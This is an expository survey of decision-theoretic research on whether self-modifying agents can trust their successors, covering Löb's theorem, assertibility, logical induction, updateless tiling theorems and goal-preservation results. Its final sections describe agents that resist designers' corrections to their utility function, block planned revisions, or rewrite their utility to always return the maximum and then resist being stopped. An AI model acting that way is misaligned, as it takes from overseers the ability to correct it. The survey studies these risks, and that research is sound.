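Weaver, whose machine couldn't act on its assistant's alert, proposed a different rule for when to act, based on a new notion called assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Weaver's axioms let the machine infer "P is assertible" from P, and "it is assertible that P(n) holds for every n" from "P(n) is assertible for every n". They don't let it infer P from "P is assertible", because a general principle of that kind would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on the principle itself.

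A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows how the missing step would lead to a contradiction. Suppose L is true. Then L is not assertible, but the axioms also imply that it is, so the machine concludes that L is false. If the machine could also infer L from "L is assertible", it could conclude that L is not assertible, since L is false. But that is equivalent to L, so the machine would have proved both L and its negation. Weaver's logic must also omit the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, which would cause similar trouble.

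The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whenever P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act when its assistant reports a proof of A. It can also act on "A or □A", where □ now stands for provability in the new system, because A is assertible in either case.

An agent could act on this, at least when it decides on each action itself. Löb's theorem keeps the necessary trust out of the axioms, so the rule for action has to include it, and the programmers have to vouch for that rule. They can if the underlying arithmetic axioms are true, because Weaver proved that the system then never proves a false arithmetic statement assertible. Consistent axioms aren't enough. If the programmers start from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", for example, the system proves that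 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, proves the consistency of a related system that also has a truth predicate.

An offspring that acts on its own is harder to approve, because every handover adds a layer of assertibility. If the offspring acts on a proof that it will reach the goal, the parent can prove only that it is *assertible* that the goal will be reached. The grandparent can prove only that it is assertible that this is assertible. Weaver's solution lets the first agent act on κ₁ layers, its offspring on κ₂ and so on, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. Ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of these equations but not all of them, because the sequence would eventually fall below zero. A proof can use only finitely many of the equations, so they don't lead to a contradiction.

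Weaver calls this system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that a standard solution exists. He also suggests a simpler approach, in which the offspring can prove theorems but not act. The red-ball program could then install a new planning routine that it doesn't fully understand, as long as the original program kept control of the arm.

### Arithmetic too weak for Gödel's theorem

Gödel's second theorem applies only to systems that can prove enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard built weaker systems that prove their own consistency. PA proves that every two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's systems can confirm particular cases, such as 2 × 6 = 12, but they can't prove at least one of these general facts. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument needs very large numbers to code proofs about proofs, and these systems can't prove that such numbers always exist.

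How much a system has to give up depends on the kind of proof it reasons about. Ordinary proofs can reuse any earlier result. Semantic tableaux test a statement by searching for a way to make it false, and they can be far longer. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) sets out where the limits fall:

| Operations the system proves always have a result | Can it prove its own consistency? |
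|---|---|
| none | yes, for ordinary proofs, in many cases |
| adding one | not for ordinary proofs, in any natural system |
| adding one and addition | yes, for tableaux, in some cases |
| adding one, addition and multiplication | mostly not, even for tableaux |

An agent could reason from one of these systems, but it would be bad at engineering. Checking a program usually means proving that its calculations always produce a result, and almost any program that controls a robot arm has to multiply forces by distances. The agent could also trust itself only to a limited extent, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

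### Consistency as an endless list

Sergei Artemov argues that PA, at full strength, can prove its own consistency. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) gives an earlier version of the argument, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) gives the latest. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the formula Gödel used, ¬□⊥, faithfully states consistency. PA's axioms hold in some unusual structures that contain infinite "numbers" alongside the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an infinite number counts as a proof of a contradiction, although it doesn't code any finite proof.

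Artemov instead treats consistency as an infinite list of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. He proves the list using a selector, a program that takes any n and writes a PA proof of the statement about n. A single PA proof shows that the selector always succeeds.

The selector uses partial definitions of truth. PA can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can for statements up to any given level of complexity. Given a derivation, the selector finds the level of the most complex line and uses the definition for that level. It then proves that the axioms in the derivation are true and that each rule preserves truth, so every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of the lines.

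A much simpler selector uses Weaver's argument that PA can prove it has a proof for each n. If n codes a contradiction, this selector derives the statement it needs from that contradiction. Artemov rejects it because it would give the reassuring answer even if PA were inconsistent. He concedes that telling the two selectors apart takes an informal judgement, but replies that logicians make the same kind of judgement when they choose ¬□⊥ over more contrived formulas. That is a fair reply to a logician, but it doesn't help an agent that only checks formal proofs, because PA proves the same kind of guarantee for both selectors.

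Artemov thinks his result removes "perceived logical barriers" to AI that verifies itself. An agent could run the selector on any derivation its offspring handed over, but a parent using PA could already accept each proof it was shown. To approve the offspring in advance, the parent would have to go from "for every n, PA proves that n is not a contradiction" to "no n is a contradiction". Artemov doesn't allow this step because it would make PA stronger, and he stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. So the parent with the two registers still can't prove that its offspring will earn the $20. It would also need something like Weaver's rule for action.

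Selector proofs also don't help with stronger offspring, because PA can't prove the consistency of PA plus ¬□⊥ even this way. They do change what counts as a proof in the hydra game. PA can prove that, for each height, it has a proof that the player beats hydras of that height, so by Artemov's standard it proves that the player always wins. The robot arm would get its reward for this only if the person giving it accepts that standard.

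### Proofs of limited length

Real agents have limited time and memory, so they can only find proofs up to a certain length. PA can prove "if P has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then P", which could remove the obstacle for such agents if they could find the proof. One way to prove it is to check every text up to that length, but with an alphabet of 100 characters there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such texts, so no agent could find the proof that way.

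Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a general argument can't take the place of the search. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Roughly, his theorem concerns a statement P(k) about a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k. If PA proves, for all large enough k, that

□_f(k) P(k) → P(k),

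then PA proves P(k) for all large enough k. An agent that could prove once and for all that its proofs within such a limit were correct would therefore have to accept falsehoods, just as in Löb's original theorem.

The same theorem can help two agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If k is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P(k) be "both programs cooperate". If P(k) has a short enough proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. PA can prove this conditional, so by Critch's theorem it proves P(k) for all large enough k.

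## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

The Löbian obstacle stops the parent with the two registers from building its offspring only because its designers required it to have a proof before acting. An agent with degrees of belief doesn't have to be certain that all its conclusions are true. It can rely on a weaker belief, which is roughly that about 99% of the things it will later consider 99% likely are true.

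The parent still needs a reason for this weaker trust. The offspring computes its probabilities with a program much like the parent's, so the parent must have beliefs about how good its own beliefs are. The most natural rules for such beliefs are self-contradictory.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

One rule for self-trust is that an agent always knows its own probabilities, so if it gives P a probability of x, it is certain that it does. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) shows that this seemingly harmless rule leads to inconsistency, using a sentence that refers to its own probability. A close variant is a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent gives G a probability below 0.5".

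- If the agent gives G a probability below 0.5, it is certain that it does, so it is certain that G is true. Its probability for G is then 1, which isn't below 0.5.
- If the agent gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, it is certain that it does, so it is certain that G is false. Its probability for G is then 0, which is below 0.5.

An agent that knows only its certainties is no better off. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers an agent that is certain of everything its axioms prove. One of those axioms is "if I am certain of P, then I am certain that I am certain of P". Let λ be equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". The agent can reason as follows:

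1. Suppose I am certain of λ. Then I am certain that I am certain of λ.
2. I am also certain that if I am certain of λ, then λ is false. So I am certain that λ is false.
3. I can't be certain of both λ and its negation, so I am not certain of λ.
4. That is equivalent to λ, so λ is true.
5. I have now proved λ, so I am certain of it, which contradicts step 3.

The axiom plays the same role as internal checking in the proof of Löb's theorem. The argument shows only that an agent can't take as an axiom that it is certain of all its certainties. It doesn't settle whether the agent could in fact be certain of them all.

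### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities. With a threshold of 90%, for example, the counterpart would be that an agent can prove P if it can prove "if I give P a probability of at least 90%, then P is true".

Armstrong tried to adapt the usual proof. Checking and combining both carry over, although combining adds the errors together. An agent that is 99% sure that P implies Q, and 98% sure of P, must be at least 97% sure of Q. Internal checking causes the problem, because exact self-knowledge is inconsistent. An agent that gives P at least 95% can be nearly certain only that it gives P at least, say, 94.9%. This small loss breaks the proof, which has to finish at exactly the threshold where it started.

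Armstrong also found a counterexample, which rules out any other proof. In it, P is the statement 3 × 5 = 12. The agent can prove that this is false, so it can prove that it gives the negation a probability of at least 99%. If it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 3 × 5 = 12 at most 1%. It can therefore disprove "I give 3 × 5 = 12 at least 90%", and since a false statement implies anything, it can prove "if I give 3 × 5 = 12 at least 90%, then 3 × 5 = 12". By the supposed theorem, it could then prove that 3 × 5 = 12.

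The register parent got stuck on almost the same statement about its own proofs. PA can't rule out that it proves both a statement and its negation, but an agent that knows its probabilities add up to 1 can rule out being confident of both. The counterexample doesn't cover agents that can prove "if I give P any probability above 0, then P is true", but an agent doesn't need to believe anything that strong to trust a successor.

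### Probabilities about probabilities

Armstrong's argument is useful only if some system can have beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction. A month earlier, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) had announced such a system, described in a paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

The paper starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability and required the probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they behave as if someone had picked one complete and consistent account of the facts at random. Every contradiction therefore has probability 0. In the paper, everything the agent's axioms prove also has probability 1.

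Exact self-knowledge would mean that P(φ), the agent's probability for φ, lies strictly between a and b *exactly when* the agent is certain that it does. The paper keeps only one direction. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes the difference as an infinitely small error. The agent is certain that its probability for φ lies within any range around the true value, however narrow, but may be unsure of the exact value.

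This weaker rule can handle G, the sentence equivalent to "I give G a probability below 0.5". The agent still can't give G 0.4, because it would then be certain of G, and it can't give G 0.6, because it would then be certain that G is false. That leaves exactly 0.5. An agent with exact self-knowledge would then be certain that its probability isn't below 0.5, and so that G is false. Under the weaker rule, the agent is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between 0.499999 and 0.500001, but it remains uncertain whether the probability is just below 0.5. It gives that possibility a probability of 0.5, which is consistent because "just below 0.5" is equivalent to G. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction in much the same way, since it may answer at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold.

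The paper proves that such probabilities exist by showing that there is a fixed point, like the forecast of 0.5625 that remained true after the red-ball program posted it. For any coherent set of probabilities, we can list all the true statements about it of the form a < P(φ) < b. Many sets of probabilities assign probability 1 to everything on that list. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set assigns probability 1 to everything on its *own* list.

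The proof doesn't provide a program that calculates these probabilities. The agent obeys the rule in every case, but it can't be certain of the general statement that it does, because that certainty leads to a contradiction, as the walkthrough explains. A post on the Alignment Forum, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that the agent can't even give a positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a similar rule about its own beliefs. PA has a similar limitation regarding its own proofs.

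### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that can have beliefs about its own beliefs. It was designed for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, the usual laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so an agent that obeyed these laws would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it had never calculated the digit.

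Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent's probability for a sentence on day n is 0.3, anyone can buy or sell shares in it that day for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

The traders in this market are programs that read each day's prices and place orders. They must be efficient, meaning roughly that their running time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can produce one.

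Most properties of a logical inductor can be proved by showing that a trader could profit if the property failed. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so every price must eventually settle. If there is no efficient way to predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

A logical inductor based on PA also comes to trust PA, up to a point. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, and for large n, the inductor is almost certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before anyone could find the contradiction, unlike a gullible program that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction in it. The inductor never becomes certain of the general statement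 that PA is consistent, because PA neither proves nor refutes that statement, and the inductor stays uncertain about all such statements. The register parent does not need the general statement, because its offspring can only read proofs of limited length.

Let G be equivalent to "on day n, the price of G will be below 50 cents". If the price were 40 cents, traders who understood G would buy, because their shares would pay $1. If it were 60 cents, they would sell. As n grows, the price on day n gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 50 cents. Traders can't prevent this by buying at every price below 50 cents and stopping at 50, because the rules require their orders to change continuously with the price.

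### Trusting one's later beliefs

In a shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, say that a good reasoner working on a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. Logical inductors do this. Their self-trust theorem is roughly

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

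Suppose φ is the statement "this order of opening the twenty crates never overloads the shelf", which follows from facts the red-ball program already has but would take it a week to work out. If the program were told today that in a week it will give φ more than 99%, it would give φ at least about 99% today. By a related theorem, the inductor's present probability is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so it does not expect its probability to rise or fall on average.

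An inductor shouldn't completely trust its later probabilities. Suppose φ is equivalent to "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that its later probability will be above 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false rather than adopt that probability. The exact theorem avoids this problem by blurring the threshold p, so that a later probability just above p counts only in part.

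This self-trust gives the register parent most of the assurance it lacked about its offspring. Suppose the offspring is the same logical inductor at a later time, and writes a pair of numbers only if it is at least 99% sure the pair is right. The parent can then be about 99% sure that whatever pair the offspring writes will be right. At exactly 99%, building the offspring has an expected value of 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80, and the parent never has to work out the numbers itself.

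The theorem applies only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. It also applies to long sequences of similar sentences, so it guarantees nothing about any particular one. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. An agent could trust all its later beliefs and still want to interfere with its later actions.

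### Trusting one's later choices

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport addressed decisions in *Understanding Trust*, a set of mathematical sketches published in March 2025. By their definition, one agent trusts another if, when offered a certain range of ways to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to use any of them. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later self even when the available modifications include some that would remove those properties.

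Under the same definition, a person can trust an AI system, and the system can trust a person who may want to shut it down. *Abram Demski*, the MATS training programme's description of his research there, presents an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case, which he studies to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI.

Ordinary expected-utility agents sometimes fail to trust themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. If it could modify itself before the toss, it would make itself pay on heads.

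Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what it would observe. It still notices that the coin landed heads, but it weighs its options using its original probabilities, so it pays the $10.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each observation separately. This can go wrong when the responses need to match. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). So it picks red whenever q is above 2/3, and may do so both times. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once.

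### Two easy theorems

Any theorem of this kind needs to assume that the world is fair, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Demski and his co-authors assume that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Suppose one robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, while another pretends to use the iron and then does everything the rewired robot does. Under this assumption, the two robots do equally well.

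The paper's first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes self-modification there is an equally good one that doesn't. UDT 1.1 may still be indifferent between the two, and the theorem doesn't determine what it does in that case.

Demski and his co-authors find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. They want a result in which the agent trusts later choices that it can't predict, which would satisfy the Vingean principle. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it works out each choice when the time comes.

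The second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 also never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if it has no coordination problems. Having no coordination problems means that whenever another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action from that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. An agent stuck on the red button violates this assumption, since pressing green both times is better overall but pressing green once looks worse. The paper itself says the theorem rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its decisions are good.

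### The third theorem

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0, but the agent now has to reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose the red-ball program chooses one action in the morning and another at noon. One of its morning options, m, is to install a rule that will make it pull the left crate at noon. Another, m′, looks the same from outside but installs nothing. The theorem has five assumptions:

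- *Limited self-modification*: A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes isn't another self-modification. Here, m fixes only what the program does at noon.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: Installing the rule is worth exactly as much as doing m′ and then pulling the left crate anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: The program can look for the best pair of a morning action and a noon action. Suppose it learned only that at noon it will do its part of the best pair, whatever that turns out to be. With a suitable morning action, it would expect to do at least as well as with the best specific pair.
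- *Action coordination*: The program is certain that the noon action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: The program is certain that at noon it will take the action that looks best, though it needn't know which action that is.

EU(a) is the expected utility of taking action a in the morning, and EU(a, b) is the expected utility of taking a in the morning and b at noon. In each maximum below, a ranges over the morning actions that don't modify the program.

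1. EU(m) = EU(m′, left crate), by fine-grained fairness.
2. This is at most the maximum of EU(a, left crate), because m′ is one of the possible values of a.
3. This is at most the maximum of EU(a, b) over all pairs, because pulling the left crate is one of the possible values of b.
4. This is at most the maximum of EU(a, the noon part of the best pair), by faith in joint argmax.
5. This equals the maximum of EU(a, whatever looks best at noon), by action coordination.
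6. This equals the maximum of EU(a), because the program is already certain that it will do whatever looks best at noon.

So installing the rule is no better than the best morning action that leaves the program unchanged. The noon action is specific up to line 3. In line 4, the program replaces it with a description of how it will choose, which is how the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle.

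### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and his co-authors also see a serious weakness in line 4. The program doesn't need to know what it will do at noon, but it has to value that unknown action at least as highly as the best action it could name. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

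A program with limited computing time could easily lack this trust in itself. Suppose it has found an order for opening the twenty crates that it expects to yield 200 red balls. It can't check every order, and it suspects that whichever one it ranks highest at noon will be one it has overrated. If it therefore expects only 190 from its noon choice, it will want to commit this morning to the order it has already found. The theorem assumes that the agent has no such doubts. A program that overestimates its noon choice also satisfies this assumption, so the theorem can show that an agent trusts itself without showing that the trust is justified.

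The paper names other weaknesses. The agent has to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which is the kind of self-reference that Christiano and his co-authors made consistent but not computable. The agent can also change only one response per self-modification, which is a severe limit. According to the paper, this limit can probably be relaxed, but some limit is likely to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of changing itself permanently.

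Researchers hope to build a more realistic theory on logical induction, but updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't fit well with logical induction. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so they are a poor guide to what an agent should have committed itself to. The agent should usually act on what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to.

A variant of the coin problem shows when such a reason would exist. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Demski and his co-authors conjecture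 that extra conditions on logical induction would make an agent treat its own calculations in this way and also yield a better tiling theorem.

### Errors that vanish on average

The 2026 draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the need to know the value of an unknown choice. It appears on the personal research site of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who gives no surname there.

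The draft first covers the case where faith in joint argmax is slightly wrong. Suppose the program values its unknown noon choice at up to ε less than the best specific pair. Then line 4 gains an extra ε, and the later lines keep it. Installing the rule can therefore look better than leaving the program alone, by at most ε. In the example above with 200 and 190 red balls, ε is 10.

The agent then faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results. The draft uses a model of learning from Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a predicted reward, and the agent tests these predictions against the rewards it receives. Under the draft's assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the best pair shrinks to zero. Errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its decision procedure add to ε, but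 they also vanish on average. The agent's probabilities need to be accurate only for statements it uses to compare actions, such as "this pair is worth more than that one".

An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose it makes an error of size 1 only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 errors, an average of 0.01 per round, and the average keeps shrinking toward zero. This is fine if the agent can recover from a bad choice. But if it can rewrite itself irreversibly, one bad round might be enough to remove the property that was supposed to tile.

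The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's morning choice carries no information about its noon choice. Without this assumption, the action that looks best can be the wrong one. In the draft's example, action A scores 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other choice, and action B scores 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in both cases, but if choosing A always coincides with the case where scores are low, and choosing B with the case where they are high, A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8.

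Ed gives two ways to do without this assumption. The agent can limit itself to situations in which its actual choice is the best response to everything it might do at the other point, and it can learn to check whether this condition holds. It then has no lasting motive to modify itself, but it may miss the best policy overall. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, while exploring in an ever smaller share of rounds. It will then learn which pair is best without any assumption about how the values are arranged. It doesn't have to try any self-modifications, because fairness guarantees that each modification is worth the same as a pair of actions it can test safely.

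Exploration requires the same choice to come up repeatedly with the same average rewards. The red-ball program could learn this way which of two crates usually holds more balls, but not which orders make the shelf collapse if the first collapse would also destroy the computer.

The draft still allows only one changed response per modification, and it assumes that the agent and its successor share a single set of probabilities. Ed lists as an open question what happens when a successor learns on its own and arrives at different probabilities, as it might if the agent built it as a separate machine.

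## Would an agent choose to change its utility function?

Tiling theorems concern whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions. An older argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, is about the agent's utility function. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to keep that function, because it is more likely to reach its goal if its future versions pursue that goal too.

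### The goal preservation argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility, according to its present utility function.
2. Replacing that function is one of the available actions, and the agent can foresee roughly what its successor would do.
3. A successor with a different utility function would usually bring about outcomes that the present function scores lower.
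4. So the agent will usually leave its utility function alone.

Suppose the red-ball program has 4 red balls and 6 blue ones. On each of the next ten days it can order either 1 more red ball or 3 more blue ones. This morning it can also edit line 1 so that it counts blue balls.

If the program leaves line 1 alone, it will order red balls and end up with 14 red and 6 blue. If it makes the edit, its successor will order blue balls and end up with 4 red and 36 blue. The current line 1 scores these outcomes 14 and 4, so the program doesn't make the edit. A program that already counted blue balls would not make the opposite edit either, since it would score 36 for keeping its line 1 and 6 for changing it.

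The argument doesn't assume that red balls are worth having or that the agent dislikes change. It gives the program no reason to refuse an edit that doubles the count, because the successor would order the same balls.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a theorem. His agent has a policy that takes the history so far and returns two things, the next action and the policy to use after that. The value of a policy π after a history h is

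v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′).

Here a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π picks, and ha′ is the history with that action added. The utility function is u, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow it. The agent's own policy, π\*, always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

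Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π\* always picks itself as the next policy. He proved it by contradiction:

1. Suppose that π\* at some point picks a different policy, π′. It changes policy only for a strict improvement, so after this action π′ must be worth more than π\*.
2. These values are averages over possible observations. There must therefore be at least one observation after which π′ is worth more than π\*.
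3. But after that observation, π\* would pick the best available pair of action and next policy, so no policy could be worth more. This contradicts step 2.

The proof assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent never changes its policy without a strict gain. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would "go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement".

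Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions under this proposition. The agent evaluates a new utility function by its future effects, but it improves its predictions by looking back at what has happened, which a single fixed policy can already do. His model also leaves out the agent's hardware, so the agent might still want a faster computer.

### Three ways to value the future

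Everitt and colleagues noticed that Hibbard's proposition also holds for an agent that doesn't understand self-modification at all. Such an agent sees no gain in changing itself, so the rule about strict gains is enough to stop it. They dropped the rule and compared three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future. The table applies their definitions to the ten-day example:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Does it foresee how the edit changes its later choices? | Score for keeping line 1 | Score for counting blue |
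|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have at the time | it makes no difference | 14 | 36 |
| Ignorant | the present one | no | 14 | 14 |
| Realistic | the present one | yes | 14 | 4 |

The *hedonistic* agent makes the edit, but a different edit can give it even more utility. Utility at each step in the model lies between 0 and 1, and Everitt and colleagues proved that the hedonistic agent can't do better than to install a function that always returns 1. The chess program does this when it types `setAgentUtility("return 1")`. With γ = 0.9, the agent then expects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible, whatever moves it plays.

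The hedonistic agent's comparison of 36 with 14 is meaningless because the two numbers come from different utility functions and aren't on the same scale. If its scores had no upper limit, the agent could raise its score just by counting every red ball as a thousand.

Once it has changed its function, the agent might care only about surviving to keep getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers could build such an agent by mistake if they made it maximise its utility at each step, as reinforcement learning does. They distinguish this from wireheading, which they define more narrowly as tampering with the evidence or reward that comes from outside the agent.

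The *ignorant* agent expects to go on ordering red balls after the edit, so making the edit and not making it look equally good. It may change itself by accident, perhaps by damaging its own circuits while moving a crate. Agents modeled as separate from their environment, like AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

The *realistic* agent refuses the edit. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy, π₁, is optimal by its original utility function, then at every later step t,

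Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Here πₜ is the policy in use at step t, after any number of self-modifications, and Q₁(h, a) is the value, under the original utility function, of taking action a after history h. So every later version of the agent chooses as well as the original would have.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version of the agent chooses optimally and considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above 0, so that one flaw makes the successor worth strictly less than the original policy, and the agent won't install it. The next version therefore also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the version after that.

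The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster routine that makes the same choices. Its utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification, which helps designers who want to allow useful changes. However, the theorem covers only situations that the agent's actions can lead to, so a later version may behave badly in situations that should never arise.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since they defined realistic agents that way. The theorem shows that neither ties nor long chains of successors will undermine this. It also shows that intelligence alone doesn't preserve a goal. A highly intelligent hedonistic agent would replace its utility function sooner than a less intelligent one, because it would find the command to do so sooner.

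Designers don't always want an agent to preserve its goals. If they get the first utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they plan to revise the function as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to stop the revisions. It may even remove its habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because each experiment lowers its expected utility.

### The self-knowledge behind the theorem

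The theorem describes how an agent evaluates changes to itself. It assumes the agent has enough self-description to know its current utility function and which actions would change it. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent knows exactly how its actions would change the function, and they suggest replacing this assumption with an ability to learn those effects. A robot that has never learned which cable powers line 1's memory could still pull that cable out, even if it wanted to keep its goal.

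The theorem also requires perfect self-prediction, because the value of each successor depends on everything it would ever do. No agent could perfectly predict a successor that plans better than it does. The informal argument requires much less prediction. The red-ball program can work out that a successor counting blue balls will leave it with few red ones, without predicting any particular order.

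The model gives the agent the correct expected values, so the agent doesn't need to establish that its own reasoning is sound. Outside the model, an agent like the parent with the two registers might want to keep its goal and still be unable to trust a successor that shares it.

### How small errors can grow

Real agents have imperfect knowledge and make imperfect choices. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) gave the realistic agent four imperfections, one at a time, and calculated the most utility it could lose from each. In the examples below, the correct discount factor is 0.9, so the most utility an agent can achieve from any point on is 10.

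| Imperfection | Example | Limit on the loss, out of 10 | Can the loss grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | utility wrong by up to 0.01 at each step | 0.2 | no |
| Wrong beliefs | probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | about 1.65 | no |
| Too much impatience | discount factor of 0.5 | 8 | no |
| Imperfect choices | first policy within 0.01 of the best | 0.01 at first, 10 after 66 steps | yes |

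The limit is 2ε/(1 − γ) if the utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, and 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) if the beliefs are wrong by up to ε.

An impatient agent can lose utility even if it never modifies itself. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values one unit of utility today the same as one unit on every later day, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. It may therefore take the single unit. With the correct factor of 0.9, the later units are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the agent loses 8.

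These losses don't grow, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standards. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to those standards, so each successor will also choose perfectly by them. The agent loses no more than it could have lost without the ability to modify itself.

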